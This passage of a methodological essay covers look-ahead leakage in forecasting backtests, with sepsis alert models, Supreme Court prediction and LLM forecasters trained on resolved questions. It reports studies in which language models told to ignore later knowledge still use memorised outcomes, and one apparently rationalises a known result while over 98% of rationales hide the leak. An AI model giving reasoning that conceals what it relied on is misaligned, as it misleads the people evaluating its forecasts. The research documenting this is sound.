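| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | Culture or antibiotics | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | Signs of inflammation with organ failure | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ failure | 0.85 |

Counting only scores from before the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered AUROC slightly under SEP-1 but not under the other two definitions.

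The lack of a drop under Sepsis-3 is weaker evidence than it looks. That definition times onset from the culture or the antibiotics, so moving the limit back to when either was ordered removes very few scores. SEP-1 times onset from the patient's condition, so doctors may act before onset. That makes it the fairest test of the three, and the small drop under it is encouraging for the updated model.

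In the lactate test, by contrast, AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless report no significant degradation under any definition, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

Part of the fall may come from a change in the patients. A second measure, which summarises how many flagged patients really have sepsis, also rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure tends to rise when sepsis is more common in the group, so the comparison may have included a larger share of very sick patients, who are harder for the model to rank. Wong and colleagues also tried the first lactate order as a limit, and their AUROC fell by at most 0.02. The two studies give different results for lactate, and neither shows how much the model detects before a doctor suspects sepsis.

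Dutta and colleagues list medications and procedures among the updated model's inputs, so it has not simply dropped those that record reactions. Its better early results must come at least partly from other changes, such as the new type of model and the local training.

### Choosing which alerts to score

Most of these results use one score per patient, and the choice of that score can reintroduce look-ahead leakage. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the updated model on 31,951 stays. They first followed the common practice of taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86.

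No nurse or doctor can tell when those eight hours begin. Like the Supreme Court backtest that scored each case on its day of decision, the method uses the date of the outcome to choose which forecasts to count. It therefore leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay.

Tuttle and colleagues then tested at each hour of each stay whether the highest score in the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with 6 under the first method. When they also silenced each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do, AUROC fell to 0.53.

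The two methods measure different things, so bias does not explain the whole gap between 0.86 and 0.62. Predicting sepsis within eight hours is harder than predicting it at some point in a stay. Wong and colleagues also scored individual forecasts of sepsis within four hours and obtained 0.75 to 0.86 with models that each health system had tuned. But the second method is closer to the experience of someone who has to respond to every alert, and in Tuttle's data the median warning time for correctly flagged patients was two hours.

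### Is a doctor's suspicion not real information?

A doctor's suspicion is among the best evidence in the record, so ignoring it can make a forecast less accurate. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital stays using background details and the items billed on the first day. The models could use which tests doctors had ordered, but not the results or any vital signs. They still predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. The comparison is rough because the two models were tested at different hospitals, but billing data clearly capture much of what doctors believe.

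The doctor who ordered a test already knows the suspicion behind it, so only the result gives them new information. If the order raises the score and the doctor treats the higher score as independent confirmation, they count the same suspicion twice. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a misleading case in which a doctor orders a test, gets a normal result and rules out the disease, but the model still shows a high risk because of the order.

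The order may be new information to other people. For someone who plans intensive care beds and has not spoken to the doctor, an 11:20 alert based partly on a blood culture order could be the first sign that a bed may be needed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend such models for staffing and logistics for this reason. Similarly, *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) points out that notes about a move to comfort care follow a decision doctors have already made. The notes don't help in deciding whether to continue treatment, but they could help a hospital plan its palliative care.

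The best evidence that recorded reactions can help patients comes from nurses. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Nurses often notice that something is wrong before the vital signs change, but according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, they find it hard to justify a concern based on subtle signs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* adds that other staff rarely read nurses' comments in the record. The score alerts doctors to concerns they may not have heard.

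NEJM Journal Watch reports on a randomised trial covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in units without it. The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the choice of inputs, but it does show that a forecast built largely on human reactions can be valuable when it reaches someone other than the person who reacted.

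### Setting the cutoff by the decision

Excluding all orders from the inputs would therefore be too strict for the bed planner. It would not be enough for the doctor, because a score based only on vital signs is still late if it rises after treatment has begun. The analyst should instead limit when a forecast counts.

Let *D* be the last moment at which someone can still make the decision, and let *ℓ* be the time that person needs to respond. A forecast made at time *t* must meet two conditions:

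1. All its inputs belong to the information set at *t*.
2. *t* + *ℓ* ≤ *D*.

The first condition prevents look-ahead leakage, and the second makes the forecast early enough to use. Many studies replace the second with *t* < *T*, where *T* is the time of the outcome. This replacement is too loose whenever people act before the outcome.

The doctor in the example is deciding whether to start looking for sepsis, so *D* is 11:00 and the 11:20 alert fails. If the bed planner must assign beds by 15:00 and needs three hours to free one, every forecast up to 12:00 counts and the same alert passes. The doctor also has to decide whether to give antibiotics. For that decision *D* is 11:30, so the alert passes if it adds something to what the doctor already knows.

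The cutoff also determines the training data. Let *Aᵢ* be the time of the first order that shows suspicion of sepsis in patient *i*. Landmarking, which builds training rows from the cases still open at each forecast time *s*, then needs one more condition:

*R*(*s*) = { *i* : *Tᵢ* > *s* and *Aᵢ* > *s* }.

At 10:00 the set contains everyone who has neither met the criteria nor had such an order. The same rule must apply to patients who never develop sepsis, or the two groups' records will end for different reasons. The model then learns to predict sepsis in patients whom nobody yet suspects of having it. It will probably have a lower AUROC than a model tested on everyone, because doctors have already found the obvious cases.

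It is hard to decide which action marks *A*, because a lactate test may be routine and a patient may receive antibiotics before surgery for reasons unrelated to sepsis. Results in the studies above differed by action, so an analyst should report results for several. Replacing *A* with the onset of sepsis under the official Sepsis-3 definition does not solve the problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians about example cases, in which the times they would start treatment differed from that onset.

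The same rule applies to the hypothetical Supreme Court case, where the order for further briefs on day 75 might move the share price of a company with money at stake. A trader who wants to trade before the market reacts should judge the model only on forecasts from before the order. The company's finance director, who has until day 150 to set money aside for a loss, can use the order and should judge the model on the later forecasts too.

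## When may the model be re-estimated, and on which outcomes?

A forecaster may re-estimate a model at any time, as long as every outcome in the training data was public by then. This rule prevents look-ahead leakage, but re-estimating too soon can still produce bad forecasts for the remaining cases, because the first outcomes to arrive often come from unusual cases.

### Learning once a year

Katz and colleagues re-estimate their Supreme Court model only when a new term opens in October. During the term, they update the number of days since argument for each pending case but keep the parameters fixed. A forecast for a January case therefore comes from a model trained only on decisions from before October, even if the Court has ruled on several cases since. In the hypothetical case, a forecaster on this schedule could use the related ruling from day 50 as an input on day 60, but would not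 train the model on its outcome until the following October.

Fixed parameters make it easier to explain why a forecast moved. When the inputs and the parameters both change, the forecaster can still separate the two effects by running the old parameters on the new inputs:

change = [ *f*(*x*₂; *θ*₁) − *f*(*x*₁; *θ*₁) ] + [ *f*(*x*₂; *θ*₂) − *f*(*x*₂; *θ*₁) ],

where 1 marks the old inputs and parameters and 2 the new ones. Suppose the probability of reversal rises from 0.55 to 0.64, and the old parameters give 0.60 on the new inputs. News about the case then accounts for 0.05 of the rise and re-estimation for 0.04. A lawyer who saw only the two forecasts might think that the whole rise came from the case.

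Even the October update is gradual. Katz and colleagues started in 1816 with a random forest of 125 trees, five for each year since 1791. Each term they added five trees fitted to all the decisions so far and left the old trees unchanged. A forest that starts with 125 trees and grows this way for ten terms has 175 trees, of which 125 were fitted without any decisions from those ten terms and only five were fitted to data that include the latest term.

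Because most trees stay the same, the same inputs are likely to produce the same prediction from one year to the next, but the forest adapts slowly. The researchers therefore discard it and fit a new one when a justice joins or leaves the Court. The new forest has no votes from a newly appointed justice to learn from, but all its trees are trained on data that includes the latest decisions.

Katz and colleagues also tried building a new random forest every term and tuning its settings each time. Accuracy improved slightly, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra computing and less stable predictions. Waiting until October to update the model probably reduces accuracy very little, because the Court issues only 70 to 90 opinions a term and the model has already been trained on about 28,000 cases. An epidemiologist cannot wait a year to update a model, because the epidemic may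 be over by then.

### Predict, record, wait, learn

Forecasters can use the same procedure on any schedule. At each forecast time *t*:

1. Collect the outcomes that have become public since the last forecast time.
2. Score the stored forecasts for those cases.
3. Add the cases to the training data, with their inputs as they stood at each stored forecast.
4. Re-estimate the model if the schedule calls for it.
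5. Forecast every pending case, and store each forecast with its date, its inputs and the version of the model.

Researchers who work with data streams call this *test-then-train*, or *prequential*, evaluation. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, trace it to Philip Dawid, who published the idea in 1984. "Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential" (*Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams*, 2018). Dawid's principle is to judge a forecasting method by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, not by how well the final version of the model fits the past.

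Many descriptions of the loop assume that each outcome arrives right after its forecast. When outcomes are late, step 2 is easy to get wrong because the model may have learned from other cases since making the forecast. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) keeps pending cases in a queue and scores each one on the forecast made when the case arrived. In the hypothetical court case, the forecaster would store the forecasts from days 30, 60 and 120 and score all three as issued on day 170.

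*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the loop live to train language models. At 20:00 each day, the system gives a model questions about events due to be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and forecasts a probability, and the system stores the search and the forecast. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates a reward for each stored forecast and updates the model's parameters. Accuracy and calibration improved over successive rounds for all three trained models. The answers could not leak into the forecasts because they did not exist when the model made its forecasts.

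Test-then-train scores include the early forecasts, which a model makes before it has learned much. Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, note that this makes them more pessimistic than scores from periodic tests on held-out data. Katz and colleagues' model performed poorly in its first decades, and they suspect that the 25 years of decisions before 1816 were too few to learn from. The model's recent scores are a better guide to how well it works now than its average over two centuries.

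### How far back should the training data go?

The forecaster also has to decide which old cases to keep. Suppose that court records begin in 1946 and someone first fits a model before the 2015 term:

| Training window | Terms used to forecast the 2025 term | Terms used to forecast the 2026 term |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1946–2014 | 1946–2014 |
| Expanding | 1946–2024 | 1946–2025 |
| Rolling (ten terms) | 2015–2024 | 2016–2025 |

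A fixed window suits a model that is hard to replace, such as when a hospital must test every new version before doctors rely on it. It is also useful for measuring how quickly a model becomes outdated. An expanding window is best when the outcome is rare or the relationships are stable, because old cases are still informative. A rolling window is better when the relationships change quickly and recent data are plentiful. McDonald and colleagues could forecast COVID-19 from only 21 days of data because the data covered 306 regions.

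Supreme Court forecasts show how old outcomes can mislead a rule when the Court's behavior has changed. Katz and colleagues tested two rules that always predict the most common past outcome. The first used all earlier terms. It still predicts "affirm", although the Court reversed in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms of their data. At the current number of cases a year, it would take decades of unanimous reversals to change that prediction. The second rule used only the previous ten terms and was right in 67.5% of cases since 1816. That figure overstates how accurate the rule would have been in real time, because the researchers chose ten terms after seeing which length worked well over the whole period.

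The random forest was more accurate than the ten-term rule even though it used an expanding window. One likely reason is that its inputs include the term and each justice's voting record, so its trees can treat a case from 1850 differently from one in 2010. The simple rules have no inputs, so they can adapt to a new era only by dropping outcomes from the old one.

Forgetting can also be gradual. With a *fading factor* of 0.9 per term, each term counts 90% as much as the next, so a term ten years before the latest counts 35% as much. Prati and de Faria, who use such weights for scoring, point out that with a rolling window a score can jump when an unusual period drops out, while fading changes the score smoothly. Training can use the same weights.

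### When the quick cases come first

If the court heard all 100 of the imaginary cases from the section on elapsed time on the same day, it would have decided 30 of them by day 90, 24 unanimously. A forecaster who retrained on these decisions would estimate an 80% chance of unanimity. Yet only 22 of the 70 pending cases, or 31%, would end unanimously, bringing the share for all 100 cases to 46%.

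The forecaster has used only public outcomes, so there is no look-ahead leakage. The estimate is still wrong because unanimous cases finish sooner. By day 90 the court has decided 52% of them, but only 30% of all cases.

Older data reduce the error. If the training data also contain one complete earlier batch of 100 similar cases, the estimate falls to 54%, and with ten such batches it falls to 47%. A short rolling window, which people choose in order to react quickly, is therefore the most vulnerable to this error.

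Early outcomes distort scores as well. On day 90, a model that gave every case an 80% chance of unanimity has a Brier score of 0.16 on the decided cases, while a model that gave every case the correct 46% scores 0.28. Once the court has decided all 100 cases, the first model scores 0.36 and the second 0.25, so a forecaster who chose between them by their day-90 scores would have picked the worse one.

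Prati and de Faria propose correcting scores by using the model's own probabilities to count pending cases until their outcomes arrive. If the model correctly gives each of the 70 pending cases a 31% chance, the expected number of unanimous decisions is 24 + 22 = 46, which is the right total. But if the model has already learned to give them 80% by mistake, the total is 24 + 56 = 80, and the correction carries the model's error into the score. Prati and de Faria acknowledge that the remaining bias depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. In their experiments, the correction recovered the true recall (the share of actual positives that a model finds) in some real datasets, but only partly repaired other measures.

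Questions with a deadline can produce an extreme version of this bias. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve to "yes" at any time, but to "no" only when the deadline passes. Among resolved questions collected in 2024, every question of this kind has the answer "yes". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when the questions had resolved.

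### Waiting, weighting, or modelling the delay

The simplest remedy is to train on a batch only after all its cases have ended. Katz and colleagues retrain yearly, which meets this condition almost automatically because the Court finishes its cases before the summer. Retraining mid-term would give their model a few dozen more cases, but quick, unanimous decisions would be overrepresented among them.

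Where new cases start every day, the forecaster can choose a waiting period *m* long enough for nearly all cases to end, and train at time *t* only on cases that started before *t* − *m*, leaving out later cases even if they have already ended. This is easy to overlook in fraud detection, where analysts may hold transactions in a buffer and then test and train on them in chunks, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024). Transactions should be grouped into chunks by the week they took place, not the week their outcomes arrived. For questions with deadlines, Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

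A forecaster who cannot wait can weight each early outcome by one divided by the chance that a case of its kind would have ended by now. In earlier batches, for example, the court might have decided 52% of unanimous cases within 90 days but only 11% of divided ones. Each early unanimous decision then counts as 1.9 cases and each early divided one as 9. The 24 unanimous and 6 divided decisions become 46 and 54, which makes the estimate correct.

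It is also sensitive to single decisions. Six cases now represent 54, so one more early divided decision would lower the estimate from 46% to 42%. The weights are also valid only if the court still works at its old speed, but Feldman found that the real Court's average time to a decision grew by about a third between the early 2000s and 2022–23. Weighting cannot help on day 50 of the example, because there are no decisions to weight.

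The third remedy is to model the waiting time with separate hazards for unanimous and divided decisions, so that the 70 pending cases count too. From the new batch, the model can estimate that 24% of cases end in a unanimous decision within 90 days and 6% in a divided one. Like any method, it must rely on older batches for what happens after day 90, because the new batch's slower cases have not ended yet.

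For a court that finishes its work every summer, waiting seems clearly best. Weighting and hazard models are more attractive for loans or fraud, where outcomes can take months and behaviour may change in the meantime. None of these methods fully solves the problem when some outcomes never arrive. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

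### Gaps between the training and test periods

As with the court cases that straddle a split date, a forecast must stay out of the training data if its outcome became public only after the test period began. People who test trading strategies call the removal of such forecasts *purging*. They sometimes add an *embargo*, which is an extra gap between the two periods. With *eᵢ* for the day an outcome became public, *c* for the start of the test and *g* for the length of the embargo, the analyst keeps example *i* only if

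*eᵢ* + *g* < *c*.

The formal rule for backtests requires purging. An embargo is a useful safety margin when the recorded dates may be too early or when events on either side of the boundary are closely connected.

Splitting the data by forecast date alone is not enough to prevent leakage. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on forecasts dated up to January 30, 2025 and tested it on forecasts from February 1. The events resolved a few days to several weeks after the forecasts, and the paper mentions no gap to let the training events resolve before the test period. A training forecast from late January could therefore concern an event in mid-February, and the model would have been trained on that outcome before it answered a test question dated February 3. Only the last weeks of the seven-month training period can overlap with the test period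 in this way. The overlap probably does not explain most of the improvement on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, but its effect is unknown.

An earlier study from the same company, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), was stricter. Its test forecasts were all dated after the last outcome in the training data.

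*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) purges whole events, dropping any that crossed the boundary between its training and test periods. The 1,338 training events opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026, and the 230 test events between March and May 2026. This prevents leakage, but it also limits the test to events that lasted less than three months, while training events could last up to nine. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how well the model forecasts longer events.

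Purging can also bring back the bias from early outcomes. If the test period starts on day 90 for the batch of 100 cases, purging removes the 70 pending cases and keeps the 30 that resolved quickly. The analyst should instead drop the whole batch, as the waiting period *m* would require.

### The order of questions when training a language model

Many developers now use resolved questions to train language models to forecast. The model receives a question and some news from before the forecast date, then outputs a probability. Training rewards probabilities close to the outcome and adjusts the parameters accordingly. After thousands of questions, the parameters contain some of the outcomes as well as a better way of forecasting.

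This makes it risky to train on questions in random order. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" before "Who will win the primaries?". Once it has learned who won the election, it can answer the second question from memory, so the reward strengthens recall instead of forecasting.

Sorting the questions by date helps, but does not remove the leak if some take longer to resolve than others:

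| Question | Date of the forecast | Date of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | March 1 | June 1 |
| B | April 1 | May 1 |

Suppose a model forecasts A in March and B in April, and B's outcome is known in May and A's in June. If the developer sorts by outcome date, the model trains on B first, so its March forecast for A uses information from May. If the developer sorts by forecast date, the model trains on A first, so its April forecast for B uses information from June. The test-then-train loop avoids both errors because the model makes each forecast on its original date and learns from each outcome only when it is known.

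Paleka and colleagues raise another objection to sorting. Suppose a model's original training data ends in January and its developer wants to use it to forecast December events. If the developer trains it on a year of questions in date order, its training will already have covered outcomes up to November when it reaches the December questions. It is therefore trained to forecast one month ahead instead of eleven. This is a problem if the model will stay unchanged for a year, but it matters less if the developer will keep re-estimating the model, because its training will then include recent outcomes in live use too.

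The evidence that question order matters in practice is weak. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 questions written from news articles and found no notable difference between sorting them by outcome date and shuffling them. Two of these researchers had also helped write the warning in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Their validation set had 207 questions, too few to reliably detect a difference of two or three percentage points in accuracy. Sorting by outcome date also leaves some of the leak in place, as questions A and B show, so the experiment had no leak-free order to compare against.

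Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, regrets not separating training and validation questions by time, but adds that in later experience this "does not affect results". The thesis's main experiment is weak evidence on whether separating them matters, because it trained models to match current market prices on questions that were mostly still open, so few outcomes could leak.

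Training on the same questions several times seems more harmful. Turtel and colleagues (2025) showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it "learns the future" and overfits badly. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues also trained in a single pass in *Do Your Own Research* (2026), using more than 2,100 questions. Blatant leaks do damage too. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions whose wording often gave away the answer, its forecasts became worse than before training.

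Developers with few questions may still want to reuse them. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the evidence it finds while a question is open, then trains on that evidence once the outcome is known. Later passes therefore cannot pick up the answer from the web, although the parameters can still memorise it. Over two rounds, as the training set grew from 600 to 1,000 examples, one model's Brier score fell from 0.651 to 0.636 and then to 0.630, on a version of the score that can exceed 1. The system writes questions that resolve the next day, like those in *FutureWorld*, so neither study shows how well live training works for slow questions such as Supreme Court decisions, where a model would typically wait about three months to learn from each forecast.

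The order of training questions affects how good the model becomes, but it cannot inflate the test score if every test forecast comes after the last training outcome. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition. The researchers turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training forecasts by asking about each event on several dates, so the model could in principle learn an outcome from one date and recall it on another. Its Brier score still improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on events from the following three months. The validation events are less well protected, because they closed in January and February 2026, while the training forecasts ran until the end of February. Using these events to choose the final version of the model may therefore have favoured one that remembered related outcomes.

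## What does a cutoff date guarantee when the forecaster is a language model?

A cutoff date guarantees a fair backtest only if it applies to both the model's training text and the pages the model can find while forecasting. Neither is easy to ensure, because developers' stated training cutoffs are approximate and search engines' date filters let through a lot of later material.

A language model learns to predict text from a collection of documents, and its parameters end up storing many facts from them. Most forecasting systems built on language models also search the web. Later information can therefore enter a backtest through the parameters *θ* or through the search results, which are part of the inputs *x*.

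Suppose a researcher backtests a language model on the hypothetical Supreme Court case that ended on day 170. For the day-30 forecast, the training text and the search results must both end by day 30. For the day-60 forecast, the search results may run to day 60, so they can include the related ruling from day 50. The search cutoff moves with each re-run, but the model usually stays the same, so its training text must end by the earliest forecast date. A model trained on text up to day 100 could fairly make the day-120 forecast, but not the day-30 or day-60 forecast.

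### How much comes from each route

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, gave three language models two sets of questions to separate leakage through search from leakage through training data. The 827 newer questions resolved after every model's training cutoff, so later information could reach the forecasts only through search. The 1,942 older questions had resolved before the cutoffs, so later information could also come from training data.

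The researchers split each model's written rationale into single claims, checked when each claim first became public, and estimated how much it moved the forecast. They then calculated

leaked share = Σ |*φᵢ*| × *ℓᵢ* ÷ Σ |*φᵢ*|,

where *φᵢ* is the estimated effect of claim *i* on the forecast, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if the claim became public after the forecast time and 0 if it did not. If a rationale has two claims with effects of 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second is too recent, the leaked share is 25%.

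| | No search, only an instruction about the date | Search with a date filter |
|---|---|---|
| Older questions | 1.0–5.2% | 4.7–13.1% |
| Newer questions | 0.2–0.6% | 16.7–18.5% |

On the newer questions, almost all the leakage came from search, even though the search tool had a date filter. The figures for leakage from training text are probably too low, because the method covers only claims that appear in the rationale, and a forecast can draw on a memorised outcome that the rationale never mentions.

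### Why a stated training cutoff can be wrong

Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users how current a model's answers are, not to certify the date for backtests. Paleka and colleagues point out that the date may describe only the main body of training text, with the developer later tuning the model on newer data about users' preferences. Some developers publish no cutoff date.

The researchers tested an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it said it had no record of a meeting. When the researchers added a hidden instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15, a date officials did not announce until November 8. This suggests that the model's training data extended past the stated cutoff but doesn't prove it, since newspapers were already discussing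 a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

Researchers also sometimes disagree about a model's cutoff. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) gives July 2024 for DeepSeek 3.2 and treats the second half of that year as unseen. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives both December 2024 and January 2025 for an experimental release of the same version. If the later dates apply to both releases, the training data covers nearly all of Benhenda's test period.

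The release date is a safer bound, because fixed parameters cannot contain information from after the model's release. Developers can still add newer facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading a model and running it without such instructions.

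Starting the test period at the model's release date instead of its stated cutoff leaves fewer questions. Paleka and colleagues consider a gap of a few months after the cutoff a prudent compromise, but developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that this gap often ends near the release date.

### Telling a model to ignore what happened

If researchers could make a model ignore training text from after a chosen date, they could test it on decades of resolved questions. They usually try to do this by telling it to "use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023", for example. Li and colleagues tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before all nine models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets.

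Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction may also work poorly in backtests on famous Supreme Court cases.

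Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than ordinary models, 0.086 against 0.064. Asking all the models to write out their reasoning changed the gaps only slightly, to 0.097 and 0.067. Yet more than 98% of the written rationales did not mention later events, so a researcher who reads them for signs of leakage will usually find nothing.

Individual rationales can be hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash plainly broke the instruction when it gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, citing how rarely wars end within a year. Li and colleagues suspect that this reasoning rationalised a known outcome, but a careful forecaster without hindsight could have given the same number. The average scores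 are better evidence than such examples.

Human forecasters on Metaculus had similar Brier scores on both sets, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the newer questions weren't much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff of January 2025, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so its lead on the 2024 questions probably came from its training text.

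Even equal scores on the two sets would not have proved that the instruction worked. For a question asked in October 2023, the instruction also excludes nine months of news that the model could legitimately use. Ignoring that news could make its forecasts worse, which could offset any gain from still drawing on the outcome.

### Looking for a drop at the cutoff

The comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 also tests for contamination. If a model's accuracy drops sharply at its training cutoff, and other models' accuracy drops at different dates, its results on questions from before the cutoff probably include memorised outcomes. The test does not require access to the training data, but it needs many questions of similar difficulty on both sides of the cutoff.

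Benhenda applied the same idea to simulated trading in five large technology stocks. Over six months of 2021, three standard language models beat buying and holding the stocks by 14 to 21 percentage points. Over the second half of 2024, their results ranged from 3 points behind to 4 points ahead. The drop suggests memorisation, but a change in the market could explain much of it. The test covered only five stocks and two periods, and a simple rule that buys recent losers, which isn't trained on any text, also fell by 11 points between the two periods.

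A cruder approach is to remove the doubtful questions. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 345 resolved questions, excludes a question for a given model if the question opened before that model's stated cutoff. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of questions correctly before this exclusion and 52.7% after it. Part of the drop may be because the remaining questions are harder, and the exclusion is only as reliable as the stated cutoff.

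### Models trained only on old text

The only sure way to keep later events out of *θ* is to leave them out of the training data. Several groups have built series of models in which each model's training data ends at the close of a different year. For the hypothetical court case, a researcher would choose a model whose training data ends before day 30 and use it for all three forecasts.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date an automated crawler copied them, not by the date printed on the page. A copy made in 2015 cannot contain an edit from 2018, although it may contain text from the 1990s.

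A model also needs example questions and answers before it can follow instructions well, and people or newer models usually write them. Yan and colleagues used a 2026 model to write about 60,000 examples per year, then used a program to reject any that contained words not in the source document, apart from common connecting words. Without this check, the examples could have included later facts that the newer model had learned.

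He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, instead screened existing examples for models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They asked GPT-4.1 to judge whether each example could have come from before 2000, and kept only those it accepted with full confidence. They acknowledge that this screening could miss something. To check, they asked each model to name the next US president after a list of the previous three. The models were right in 67 of 83 tests on elections before their cutoffs and in none on elections after them.

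The president test can reveal a blatant leak, but a model that fails to name the next president may still have one. The 2024 version missed two of the six presidents it should have been able to name, so these models can lack a fact that was in their training text.

The main drawback of date-limited models is weak general ability. An automatic judge rated the Answers from He and colleagues' models to everyday instructions better than those from a similar-sized unrestricted model only 13% to 17% of the time. The unrestricted model was also trained on 31 times as much text, so the date limit was not the only difference. Yan and colleagues' models match other small models on average, but they scored about 23% on a four-choice test of academic knowledge, no better than guessing.

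Larger models narrow the gap with unrestricted ones. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters, about three times as many as Yan and colleagues' model, on roughly ten times as much text. It averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size, and 66.1% for the older LLaMA-7B. It trails Gemma by about one point on a test of everyday physical reasoning but by 20 points on a set of difficult science questions, so Kelly and colleagues' claim that eliminating look-ahead leakage reduces performance "very little" is fair for only some of the tests.

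Yan and colleagues also used their dated models to measure the leak in a larger study, rating 61,290 headlines as good or bad news for a company's shares. When a model from the previous year rated each headline, a rise of one standard deviation in the signal was associated with a 0.283 percentage point higher return the next day. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. The 2024 model also scored slightly higher on general tests, so its greater ability may explain a little of the difference.

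All these models are far smaller than those that lead today's forecasting tournaments. He et al. suggest treating their results as a conservative lower bound on what someone could have forecast at the time. Testing a model with a few billion parameters does not show how well a current leading model forecasts.

### What a date filter lets through

Even a model whose training data contains nothing from after its cutoff can find the outcome on the web. Many researchers try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited two such filters on resolved questions from Metaculus. For each question, they generated 10 to 20 searches, set the filter's cutoff to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about later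 events.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

The grades are reasonably reliable. On 134 pages that people also graded, the model's grade exactly matched the human grade 76% of the time, and most mismatches were between neighbouring grades.

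Leakage was more common with older cutoffs. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because website owners had more time to update the older pages. This difference alone may make a system look better in the early years of a long backtest than in the recent ones.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts by giving a language model different groups of pages:

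| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a major leak or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

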